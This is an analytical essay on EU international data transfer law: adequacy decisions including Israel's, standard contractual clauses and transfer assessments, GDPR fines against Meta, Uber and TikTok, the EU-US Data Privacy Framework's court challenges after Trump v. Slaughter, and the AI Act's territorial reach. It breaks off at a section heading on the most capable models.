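Seventeen civil society groups, coordinated by the network European Digital Rights, wrote to the Commission in April 2024 to question its renewal of Israel's adequacy status that January. They asked about the rule of law, the powers of the intelligence agencies and transfers beyond Israel's recognized borders. They received no reply and wrote again in June 2025. The 2011 decision covers only Israel within its 1967 borders, but the groups argued that nothing enforces this limit in practice. The Israeli police headquarters, for example, is in occupied East Jerusalem. The groups also objected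 to the use of surveillance and AI targeting systems in Gaza.

Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, defended the decision in answer to members of the European Parliament. He said that the Commission had analysed the wider legal system as well as the privacy rules, and had negotiated significantly stronger safeguards, which Israel put into law before the war began. A spokesperson added that an adequacy assessment concerns data that commercial entities in the EU send to those abroad.

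McGrath's answer is somewhat convincing. The new safeguards exist, and adequacy was never meant to be a general sanction for a government's conduct. The critics described how Israeli agencies might reach European data, but Computer Weekly's account of their letters includes no documented case of the army using data transferred under the decision. Much of what Israel knows about people in Gaza presumably comes from its own surveillance.

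The spokesperson's answer is too narrow. Article 45 expressly covers human rights, defence and national security law, even when a transfer is between companies, and government access was the main issue in both Schrems judgments. Israel's new duties also exempt the use of data to protect national security, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The Commission's published review gave outsiders little help in judging whether the agencies respect that limit. The Commission also left the critics' questions unanswered for more than a year.

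This shows that the Commission can leave a contested decision in place without answering its critics in detail, and that only the courts can make it answer them. It does not prove that the Commission kept a country on the list while believing it to be inadequate.

In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority objected to an Israeli rule requiring aid organisations working in the Palestinian territories to register and hand over personal data about their staff and their staff's families (Kroet, 2025). *Concerns on Israel's registration requirements imposed on NGOs* (Talus, 2026) lists the material Israel wanted, including CVs, passport copies and donors' names. In April 2026 Talus asked the Commission whether Israel's adequacy decision covers these transfers and, if so, what the Commission intended to do. If the decision does cover them, the Commission has to judge whether the demands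 are compatible with adequate protection. If it doesn't, European charities need another legal basis for sending the data to the Israeli ministry.

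## From 2020: transferring data without an adequacy decision

Companies can send personal data to a country without an adequacy decision if they supply their own safeguards under Article 46 of the GDPR. They mostly use standard contractual clauses, which bind a sender and a recipient, or binding corporate rules, which cover transfers within one corporate group. The article also allows other safeguards, including certificates and codes of conduct. Standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules both consist of promises by companies, which are little use if the recipient's government can override them. Since Schrems II, companies sending data have had to check for themselves whether it can.

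### The 2021 clauses

In June 2021 the Commission replaced its older clauses, which dated from 2001 and 2010, with a new set annexed to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). Companies choose one of four modules and fill in the details, but must otherwise use the text as written. They may add safeguards that don't contradict it.

| Module | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
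| One | Controller to controller | A hospital in Lyon sends records to a Kenyan institute that decides for itself how to study them |
| Two | Controller to processor | The hospital sends dictated notes to a Kenyan transcription company |
| Three | Processor to processor | A French transcription company passes the hospital's notes to a Kenyan subcontractor |
| Four | Processor to controller | A French payroll bureau returns staff data to the Kenyan employer that hired it |

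The hospital's patients can enforce most of the contract in a European court and claim compensation, even though they do not sign it. Under the first three modules, the Kenyan recipient also agrees to answer questions from the European data protection authority, accept its audits and follow its orders. This partly makes up for the authority's lack of power abroad, which had worried the Article 29 Working Party in 1998.

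Under Clause 14, both companies warrant that they have no reason to believe that law or practice in the recipient's country will prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. Before giving this warranty, they must consider the type of data, the recipient's industry, the number of companies in the chain, the relevant laws and any extra safeguards. They must record this assessment in a document, called the transfer impact assessment, and show it to the authority on request. Under Module Four, these duties apply only if the European processor has added data that it collected in the EU.

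The recipient must tell the exporter, and where possible the person concerned, when a public authority demands the data or when the recipient learns that an authority has accessed them directly. If the law forbids telling them, the recipient must do its best to get the ban waived. It must also check whether each demand is lawful and challenge any that it has reasonable grounds to think unlawful, if necessary on appeal.

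But the European Commission made the requesting country's law the test of whether the recipient can challenge a demand for data. A demand under Section 702, the American surveillance statute at issue in Schrems II, might comply with American law and still go further than EU law permits, and the recipient would then have no grounds to challenge it.

If the exporter learns that the recipient can no longer comply, the clauses require it to look for additional safeguards and to suspend the transfer if it finds none that would work. It may then end the contract. This last protection therefore depends on a company interrupting a service that it pays for and probably needs.

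### Binding corporate rules

Binding corporate rules suit a group that constantly moves data between its own companies. A hotel chain based in Chicago could use them to receive staff records from its Spanish hotels, but not to send those records to an outside payroll firm.

Article 47 of the GDPR requires the rules to bind every company in the group and its employees, give people enforceable rights, and describe the data, purposes and countries involved. The rules must also provide for complaints, audits and staff training. A company within the EU has to accept liability for violations by members outside it, so a receptionist in Spain could sue there over a violation by the head office in Chicago.

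The group applies to a lead authority, usually the one in the country of its European headquarters. Other national authorities comment on the draft, the EDPB gives an opinion, and the lead authority then approves the rules. The EDPB has more power here than over adequacy decisions, because it can issue a binding decision if the lead authority does not follow its opinion.

Approval of binding corporate rules commonly takes more than a year. The cost, mostly lawyers' fees and staff time, varies too much for a single figure to be useful, but it is plainly more than a small company would spend. Roughly 130 corporate groups had approved rules when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and authorities have approved dozens more since. The Data Privacy Framework has many times more members. Even after approval, a group must still assess the law of each country that receives the data.

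### A payroll file and an American cloud provider

The European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) set out six steps for making such an assessment. Suppose a furniture maker in Stuttgart with 300 employees wants an American cloud provider to run its payroll.

The first step is to map the transfer. The file contains names, salaries, bank details and sick leave. It also records religious affiliation, because German employers deduct church tax. The firm should remove anything the provider does not need, such as emergency contacts. It must also find out who can open the file. If the provider stores it in Frankfurt but engineers in Seattle can read it, the firm is still transferring data to the United States. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' summary, *EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 and 02/2020 on transfers of personal data*, exporters should aim to know about onward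 transfers too, even when there are many subcontractors.

Next, the firm identifies its legal basis for the transfer. If the provider has certified under the current adequacy decision for the United States, the firm can rely on that and needs no transfer impact assessment. If not, the firm signs the standard contractual clauses, using Module Two.

In the third step, the exporter assesses American law and practice. In 2021 this was difficult, because Section 702 applies to cloud providers and the Court of Justice had just found the statute's limits inadequate. The EDPB's final text still let an exporter proceed if it could show that it had no reason to believe the authorities would apply such a law to its data in practice. A furniture maker exporting its payroll needed better evidence for this than the assumption that an intelligence agency was unlikely to want the data. The provider's record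 of past requests could help, though the clauses allow companies to rely on their own experience only under strict conditions.

The assessment is easier in 2026 because American safeguards introduced since 2022 also protect data sent under contracts, and the firm can use the Commission's analysis of them. If a court rejected that analysis, the firm would have to redo the assessment.

If the destination country's law is a problem, the fourth step is to add safeguards. Whether they are enough depends on what the provider does with the data.

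| Arrangement | Does encryption solve the problem? |
|---|---|
| The provider stores a backup that the firm encrypted before sending it, and only the firm has the key | Yes, if the encryption is strong enough to resist the foreign authorities |
| The provider encrypts the file and keeps the key | No, because the authorities can demand the key as well |
| The provider calculates wages and pays the staff | No, because it needs readable data |
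| The provider calculates wages from numbered records, and only the firm can match the numbers to names | No, but removing the names may be enough if nothing else in the records identifies anyone |

The last arrangement would be hard to achieve in a small company. Even if numbers replace the names, the highest salary in the file probably belongs to the managing director, and the provider needs bank details to pay anyone.

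The EDPB could find no technical measure that would protect data sent to a cloud provider that needs to read it, where surveillance law goes too far in practice. It reached the same conclusion about staff abroad who open European files for ordinary business purposes. Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data*, a commentary on the 2020 draft, called this strictness regrettable because both arrangements are so common. But the technical point is sound. In a decision published in January 2022, Austria's data protection authority applied similar reasoning to Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic. Google's encryption of the data did not help because Google could be made to hand over the keys.

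In 2021 the Stuttgart firm might therefore have kept an encrypted backup in the United States and hired a European provider to calculate wages. The fifth step is to complete any formal procedure that the new safeguard requires. This would have been short for the firm, because adding encryption does not contradict the clauses and needs no permission. The sixth step is to repeat the assessment at suitable intervals.

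### Meta, Uber and TikTok

Meta used the 2021 clauses and added its own safeguards, but the Irish authority found these did not make up for the problems the Court had identified in American law. Encryption of the kind that protects a backup was not an option, because a social network can't work on data that only its European subsidiary can read. The Irish authority proposed to suspend the transfers without a fine. Other national authorities objected, and in April 2023 the EDPB ordered the Irish authority to add a fine, which the Irish authority set at €1.2 billion.

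The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in August 2024 after finding that it had sent drivers' data to the United States for over two years without a valid legal tool. The data included identity documents, location records and, in some cases, criminal and medical information. More than 170 French drivers had complained about the company.

Uber removed its contract clauses in August 2021, apparently concluding that it no longer needed them. The European Commission had restricted that year's new clauses to recipients whose processing did not already fall under the GDPR, and Uber's American parent was directly subject to it. The Dutch authority held that Uber still needed a transfer tool, which fits the EDPB's view that sending data abroad counts as a transfer even if the recipient must obey the GDPR. In September 2024 the Commission announced plans for additional clauses to cover this situation.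 Uber called the fine unjustified and said it would contest it. The authority expected the appeals to take about four years.

TikTok stored European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely. In April 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million (€485 million for failing to ensure adequate protection and €45 million for not properly telling users about the transfers), according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. The authority also gave the company six months to comply or stop the transfers.

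The authority objected that TikTok had not shown that protection in China was essentially equivalent to that in the EU, even though TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage that differed materially from EU standards. The authority did not claim that Chinese agencies had taken the data. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry.

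TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court let the transfers continue in the meantime. It thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, whereas the harm to TikTok from a suspension would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. TikTok had argued that an exporter only had to satisfy itself that the data was protected. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that the exporter must be able to demonstrate that the data is protected. The authority may examine whether the company's assessment was good enough, and can establish a breach from a gap in it without having to study the foreign law independently.

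TikTok had more success challenging the order to stop the transfers. The court cancelled the order and sent the question back to the authority, because the authority had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference to the order. TikTok can continue the transfers while the authority reconsiders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*).

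The amount of the fine is also still open. On 29 July 2026 the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the Court of Justice, according to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

Companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in Irish data protection fines, according to the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), so Meta's €1.2 billion fine must still have been outstanding. The Data Protection Commission (2026) explains that a fine in Ireland becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and that an appeal blocks collection. It has also said that many of its fines depend on one key case, according to TheStory.ie (2026).

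A delayed fine can still deter, since a company that expects to pay €1.2 billion one day has a reason to change its behaviour now. But an order to stop transferring data would protect users sooner. Meta didn't have to obey its order because of the next adequacy decision, and the High Court has cancelled TikTok's order.

### Thousands of private judgements about foreign law

The Commission spent years in talks with American officials before its first two decisions on the United States, and the Court annulled both. Critics find it strange that EU law now requires every exporter to make a similar judgement alone. The law firm Paul Hastings accepted that the EDPB could not have reviewed every country's laws itself, but it is even less reasonable to expect an exporter such as a furniture maker to do so. A commentary on LexBlog added that an exporter may not know about all the onward transfers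 it is responsible for.

The criticism somewhat exaggerates the task. The Stuttgart firm only has to decide whether American law threatens this payroll file at this provider, not whether the United States as a whole protects data adequately. That is fairly easy for an encrypted backup, but for readable data the firm has to understand Section 702 and how the agencies use it, which is most of what the Commission had to understand.

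TikTok's case strongly supports the critics. The company could afford several expert opinions on Chinese law and still failed to produce an assessment that satisfied the authority. The High Court's ruling also means that an authority can punish a poor assessment without deciding what the foreign law permits. That is sensible for the authority, which has limited staff, but a second company sending data to China may learn from the case how to write a better assessment without learning whether it is allowed to send the data.

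The work is especially expensive for small firms. In their 2020 study, the New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated that losing adequacy would cost a British company an average of about £3,000 if it had fewer than ten employees, £10,000 if it was small, almost £20,000 if it was medium-sized and £163,000 if it was large. These estimates, which cover contracts and other compliance work as well as assessments, suggest that large companies would pay much less per employee than small ones.

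Much of this spending is duplication. If a thousand firms use the same American payroll provider, each needs a document about the same statutes. Many probably buy a template or adapt one from the provider, which the clauses oblige to supply relevant information. This saves money, but the provider has a conflict of interest, because it would lose customers if its country's law failed the test. The exporter has a similar conflict, because it would then have to find another supplier. The Commission's mistakes over the United States may have resulted more from this kind of pressure than from ignorance, and companies are under at least as much of it.

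Public authorities could do more of the research once for all exporters. The EDPB has commissioned and published a study on government access to data in China, India and Russia, but an exporter cannot tell from it whether a transfer is lawful.

Authorities also seldom see the assessments, since companies hand them over only on request. Fines for transfers by ordinary exporters are rare and much smaller than those against the technology companies. In 2023, for example, Sweden's authority fined the telecommunications company Tele2 about €1 million (12 million kronor) over its use of Google Analytics. An authority will probably never contact a small firm about a careless assessment.

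The main argument for contracts is that they keep transfers possible when an adequacy decision is struck down. When the Court annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020, many companies already had standard contractual clauses in place. In a 2019 survey by the privacy association IAPP and the consultancy EY, 88 per cent of respondents that exported data from the EU used these clauses, and 60 per cent used Privacy Shield. Late in 2020, DigitalEurope and three other business associations surveyed 292 companies and found that 85 per cent used the clauses. Both surveys probably overrepresent larger companies with privacy staff. Contracts are also the usual way to transfer data to the many countries that the Commission has never assessed, such as India. Without them, a hospital or manufacturer would have few lawful ways to use suppliers there.

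How well contracts can replace an adequacy decision depends on why the decision failed. The Court annulled Privacy Shield over government access and redress, and a contract cannot change either. If the Court had instead annulled it because American companies ignored its principles, a contract with enforceable rights and European audits might have fixed the problem. Meta used contractual clauses to keep transferring data for almost three years after Schrems II, but in the authority's view those transfers were unlawful throughout. The firm in Stuttgart could lawfully have kept its encrypted backup in the United States during the same period, because the backup's protection did not depend on the American government's restraint.

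## 2022 to 2026: the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and the challenges to it

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits what American intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data. The order was meant to answer the two objections in Schrems II: that American law did not confine surveillance to what was necessary, and that Europeans had no independent body to complain to. A Justice Department regulation set up such a body, the Data Protection Review Court. The Commission relied on the order and the regulation when it adopted its third adequacy decision on the United States, for the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

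The decision has a commercial side, which covers the duties of self-certified companies and the FTC's enforcement of them, and a government-access side, which covers the limits on American agencies and the redress available to Europeans. Both Schrems judgments concerned only government access, as Christakis, Propp and Swire point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. The distinction also determines whether companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses, which depend on the executive order's safeguards but not on the FTC.

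### The executive order

The order covers signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Agencies may conduct it only when it is necessary for an intelligence priority that officials have formally validated, and only in proportion to that priority. Unlike President Obama's 2014 directive, the order uses the EU law vocabulary of necessity and proportionality. It applies to collection under Section 702 and under Executive Order 12333, such as the tapping of seabed cables.

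Bulk collection is still legal. The agencies must prefer targeted collection where it would work, and may use bulk data only for listed purposes, such as countering terrorism or espionage. The president can add purposes to the list, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

Letting Europeans sue in American courts would rarely have provided redress, because someone who cannot find out whether an agency read her messages usually can't show standing. Congress could have created a special tribunal by statute, but in 2022 Christakis and his colleagues expected such a statute to provoke litigation over whether Congress may protect the tribunal's judges from dismissal. The Biden administration therefore used an executive order and a regulation to limit the executive branch.

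### A complaint about an American agency

If the guest in Seville, whose hotel booking went to Chicago, suspects that the NSA has obtained it, she can complain to Spain's data protection authority. She must describe the data and what she thinks went wrong, but she doesn't have to show that an agency collected anything. The authority verifies her identity, checks that the complaint is complete and forwards it to Washington.

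The Civil Liberties Protection Officer examines the complaint first. This official works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, and can read their classified files. If an agency broke the order or certain other American rules, the officer can impose a binding remedy, such as deleting the booking. The director may not interfere with the review. But the officer is part of the intelligence community, so a process that ended there would have faced much the same objection as Privacy Shield's ombudsperson.

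The Spanish authority then forwards the guest a standard reply that the officer either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without specifying which.

The guest has 60 days to apply to the Data Protection Review Court, and the agency may also apply. Three judges hear the case. The attorney general appoints them from outside the government for fixed, renewable terms, does not supervise their daily work and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. A special advocate with a security clearance argues for her interests. The advocate is not her lawyer and cannot tell her anything classified, so she has to contest a decision she has never seen. The judges can replace the officer's decision with their own, which binds the agencies.

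At the end she receives the same kind of reply as before. Nobody tells her whether the NSA had her booking, broke a rule or deleted anything. She could learn more only if the government later declassified the information.

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a foreign spy could otherwise use the procedure to find out whether the NSA was watching. European oversight bodies are secretive too. Christakis and his co-authors compare the review court to the French surveillance commission and a similar German body. The court has a clear advantage over the French commission, which can only recommend that the government correct a violation. But outsiders can't tell from the court's replies whether it ever rules against an agency, so they depend on somebody with access to the files to check. The executive order relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency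 that reviews surveillance programmes, to do this.

### Latombe's case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament and of the board of the French data protection authority, asked the General Court to annul the new decision. He sued in a personal capacity, as a user of services that send his data to the United States. The court dismissed the case, T-553/23, on 3 September 2025. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) gives the fullest account of his arguments, all but one of which concerned government access.

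| Side | Argument by Latombe | Answer by the General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | The review court depends on the executive, since the attorney general consults the oversight board, itself an executive body, before appointing judges | The board must be bipartisan and its members cannot hold government posts; the rules on judges protect their independence |
| Government access | The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law" | The safeguards in the founding text matter, not its formal status |
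| Government access | American law permits indiscriminate bulk collection | The surveillance statute authorizes only targeted collection, and the executive order limits collection sufficiently |
| Government access | No independent body approves bulk collection beforehand | Schrems II requires only judicial review afterwards, which the review court provides |
| Government access | The president can secretly add purposes for bulk collection | This does not breach the standards that the Strasbourg human rights court set in a case against Russia |
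| Commercial | American law has no general ban on fully automated decisions about people | The GDPR often still applies, American laws cover fields such as credit and employment, and few cases fall outside both |

On independence, the court gave weight to the rule that only the attorney general can dismiss a judge of the review court, and only for cause, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*. The ombudsperson had no such protection and no power to bind the agencies, so the new system corrects the two faults the Court of Justice named in 2020.

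The General Court's answer on prior approval is more vulnerable. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, objects that the judges relied mainly on Big Brother Watch, the Strasbourg judgment that tolerated bulk interception. They set aside La Quadrature du Net, in which the Court of Justice had been stricter with the EU's own member states. In Schrems II the Court of Justice had chosen the Charter over the Strasbourg convention as its standard, so it may well disagree with the General Court on this point. Nash also thinks the General Court read these precedents narrowly.

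Allioui makes a weaker point about wording. She observes that the General Court required "substantial" rather than "essential" equivalence, and suspects that it applied a lower standard. But the difference seems to come from translation, because the French text of Schrems I also used "substantiellement équivalent".

The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, even though the president had removed several members of the oversight board before the judgment. In Schrems I, by contrast, the Court of Justice said that judges must consider what has happened since the Commission adopted a decision. Allioui treats this as a departure from precedent. Nash attributes the difference to the type of case, which is the better explanation. Latombe brought a direct action for annulment, in which the court decides whether the decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it. Schrems's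 cases instead reached the Court of Justice as questions from an Irish court. The judgment therefore establishes little about the adequacy of American protection in 2025.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he relies on four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, and distorted the evidence.
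- It was wrong to treat the legal form of the text that created the review court as unimportant.
- It misread Schrems II, La Quadrature du Net and Big Brother Watch when it held that bulk collection needs no prior approval.
- It contradicted itself and erred in law in accepting the president's power to add secret purposes.

The second ground could matter most in the long run. If the Court of Justice decided that only a statute can establish an adequate tribunal, the United States would have to return to legislation, the option its lawyers rejected in 2022.

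Latombe did not appeal on automated decisions, so all four grounds concern government access. If he wins, companies that use contracts instead of the framework will also have to reassess their transfers. The General Court never decided whether the adequacy decision affected him closely enough to give him the right to sue, and Nash thinks the Court of Justice could dismiss the appeal for that reason, without ruling on the four grounds. The appeal was still pending when Duball reported on it on 19 November 2026.

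### The Supreme Court ruling on the FTC

The next challenge to the framework came from an American court and concerned its commercial side. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By statute the president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

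On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statutory protection of FTC commissioners against dismissal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss anyone else who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them for penalties, and the majority considered all of this executive work.

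The European Commission had relied on that protection. Its 2023 decision described the FTC as an independent authority and listed the three permitted reasons for removing an FTC commissioner, as Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*.

Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). It argued that the EU treaties and the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. It counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. The next day, noyb added in a letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), that no other American body could take over from the FTC, because the private complaint services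 have no general power of enforcement and the president now controls the Department of Transportation just as firmly. It asked the Commission to repeal the decision in an orderly way, with transition periods, so that companies would not face another sudden cut-off like those after Schrems I and II.

Schrems overstated the case when he declared that the United States no longer had any independent authorities. The Supreme Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). State attorneys general also enforce state privacy laws independently of the president. But neither the Federal Reserve nor the attorneys general supervise the framework, so these exceptions don't help the Commission much.

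The EDPB was more restrained. In a letter to Commissioner McGrath on 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), its chair wrote that an independent supervisory authority was one of the key elements of adequacy. She pointed to the passage on dismissal in the Commission's decision and asked the Commission to "closely assess" the effect of the ruling. She didn't ask for repeal or mention the review court.

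American officials see no practical effect from the ruling. According to Duball, Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department told a conference in November 2026 that the FTC remained "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. He cited the FTC's existing consent orders and its letters of commitment to the European Commission. He also regarded the ruling as largely about the internal workings of the American government.

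Greenstein is right that the FTC has lost no powers, but the EDPB had asked about the FTC's independence. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to pursue a company the president favours. Dvoretzky and his colleagues expect FTC policy to follow presidential priorities more closely.

It is uncertain how much the FTC's reduced independence matters legally, because the Court of Justice has never ruled on the commercial side of an adequacy decision for the United States. The Commission could argue that equivalence permits different institutions, and that free complaint bodies, binding arbitration and the panel of EU authorities compensate for a less independent FTC. But those bodies mostly act only on complaints, and very few Europeans complain. In Schrems II, the Court objected that nothing in the Commission's decision protected the ombudsperson from dismissal. The Commission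 would probably find it hard to persuade the same Court that an FTC with no such protection still has the independence the GDPR requires.

### Whether the ruling reaches the review court

In its letter, noyb also claimed that Slaughter applies "equally" to the government-access side. It argued that if Congress cannot make an executive body independent, a president cannot do so by an internal order, which any successor could overturn anyway. Because the Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department, noyb concluded that the court, like the FTC, had lost its independence.

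Christakis, Propp and Swire reply that Slaughter prevents Congress from restricting the president, whereas the review court's judges are protected by limits that the executive placed on itself, which the Supreme Court has long enforced. In United States v. Nixon, the Watergate case of 1974, the Court held that a Justice Department regulation giving authority to a special prosecutor bound the executive as long as it remained in force. The majority in Slaughter cited Nixon with approval.

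They give two more reasons. The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether judges of specialized tribunals outside the ordinary federal courts, such as the Tax Court, may be protected from dismissal. Also, the attorney general, not the president, appoints the review court's judges. This probably makes them "inferior officers", and the Supreme Court has upheld protection from dismissal for officials of that class.

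The argument from Nixon is the strongest of the three, and it answers noyb's claim that one ruling disposes of both institutions. The other two show only that the law is unsettled. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why specialized tribunals should escape the majority's logic, since the majority had classed deciding individual cases as executive work. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling raises the question whether a president could directly remove an inferior officer appointed by a department head. Christakis and his co-authors write that eight justices "rejected" extending the ruling to such officials, but that is too strong, because the majority left these questions open.

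Their reply also does not resolve noyb's other objection. They accept that the limits last only as long as the order and the regulation do. To change the regulation, the attorney general would have to follow a public procedure and give reasons, but a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Nash notes that President Trump revoked more than 80 orders on the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14086 was not among them. American companies would probably lose the adequacy decision if it were revoked, so the government has a commercial reason to keep it, though not one that a Spanish hotel guest can enforce.

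This weakness predates Slaughter, and the General Court accepted it when it held that safeguards matter more than legal form. Slaughter may even have strengthened the case for the executive route. Many advocacy groups insisted in 2022 that only an act of Congress could satisfy the EU's courts. If Congress had passed one, the review court's judges would now be protected by a statutory limit on the executive, the kind of protection that the FTC's commissioners have just lost.

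On the commercial side, a fact that the Commission gave as a reason for its finding is no longer true after the ruling. The government-access rules that the General Court approved remain in force, but it is unclear whether the Court of Justice will accept them.

### The oversight board and Section 702

Two other events since 2025 have tested how the Commission carries out its duty to monitor American law, this time on the government-access side.

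Early in his second term, President Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. According to Nash, litigation over the firings was continuing in November 2025, and the board lacked a quorum and was unlikely to be able to open new investigations. The board oversees how the redress system works, and the attorney general consults it before appointing judges to the review court. The General Court had cited the board's bipartisan membership as a reason to trust those appointments.

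Slaughter doesn't necessarily settle whether the removals were lawful. The Supreme Court left room for bodies that only investigate and inform, which might not exercise executive power at all. noyb argues that the board's independence is now unconstitutional as well, but it also says the board has only ever gathered information. For Europeans, whether the removals were lawful matters less than whether the board can still act. The review court's judges keep their protection without the board, but if the board can't act, it can't check how agencies and judges handle complaints, and the complainants never learn the outcomes themselves.

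The second event concerns Section 702, the statute behind the PRISM and UPSTREAM programmes, which Congress authorises for limited periods. The latest renewal only moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026), and Congress then let the law lapse. A month later, lawmakers appeared to be in no hurry to act, as Roll Call reported in *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Surveillance continues because existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress sat, while opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden demanded major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November.

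It is unclear whether Europeans would be better protected if the surveillance statute lapsed in March 2027. The agencies might rely more on Executive Order 12333, under which no court approves the collection. The General Court's reasoning that collection under the statute is targeted would not cover collection under Executive Order 12333. The limits in the 2022 order would still apply, so protection would depend even more heavily on a text that the president can revoke. The warrants under debate would mainly protect Americans whose messages turn up in the collected data. The Commission has to follow these developments, although it cannot know what the next version of the law will contain.

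### A finding that stays in force

By November 2026 the Commission had not suspended, amended or repealed its decision. Louisa Klingvall, who heads the Commission's data flows unit, said the consequences of Slaughter were under "ongoing assessment" with American officials, Duball reports. She said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side and did not affect contracts and other transfer tools, and that the Commission would continue to defend the framework. It was unclear how the Commission had replied to the EDPB's letter.

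Klingvall's distinction is correct, but it doesn't justify the decision. If the commercial side failed, companies that rely on the framework alone, as many small members probably do, would have no legal basis to transfer data until they signed contracts.

The Commission has a reasonable case for waiting. The FTC still enforces the law, nobody has shown that it spared a participating company on the president's instructions, and repealing the adequacy decision would disrupt thousands of companies. But the Commission had warning well before the judgment, because the president fired the two FTC commissioners fifteen months earlier, disregarding the protection that the Commission's decision described, and had removed the oversight board's members before that. Dvoretzky and his colleagues doubt that the Commission will repeal the decision over Slaughter, given how often it has found the United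 States adequate despite objections from regulators, activists and the Court.

An adequacy decision can thus rest on foreign institutions that change overnight, and remain in force after they do. The FTC's legal independence ended on a Monday in June, and the next day the hotels in Spain could still send their bookings to Chicago. The procedure does not automatically suspend a finding when one of its stated reasons is no longer true. Either the Commission has to act, or somebody has to bring a case that allows judges to consider events since 2023. Schrems told the IAPP in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting one, but they had not filed it by 19 November. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in a case that began with his complaint against Facebook seven years earlier.

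## 2021 to 2024: an AI Act without adequacy decisions, and proposals to certify countries

Adequacy decisions deal with data that leaves Europe. With foreign AI models, the concern is what comes in, and the EU can impose its own rules when developers want to sell to Europeans. The Commission proposed the AI Act on this basis in 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with no counterpart to the adequacy decision. In 2023, by contrast, a group of researchers proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, with trade bans against those that failed.

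### Rules that apply on sale

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. If a developer in Toronto offers a model to companies in Lyon, the developer itself has to meet the Act's requirements, so the Commission doesn't need to know how well Canada supervises AI.

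The Act applies even if the developer sells only online. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, for instance as a download or through a cloud service. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Toronto developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU before release.

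Another clause covers foreign AI systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used there. *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, explains that this keeps companies from evading the Act. A European company could otherwise send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system on it, and use the results at home. The EU restricted data exports in 1995 out of a similar worry, but here it extends its own law to the contractor instead of judging the contractor's country.

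The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Toronto developer trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory, Europeans would depend on Canadian oversight to prevent a theft or an accident. The quality of foreign supervision matters most to the EU in cases like this, but the Act has no procedure for assessing it.

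### Duties for the most capable models

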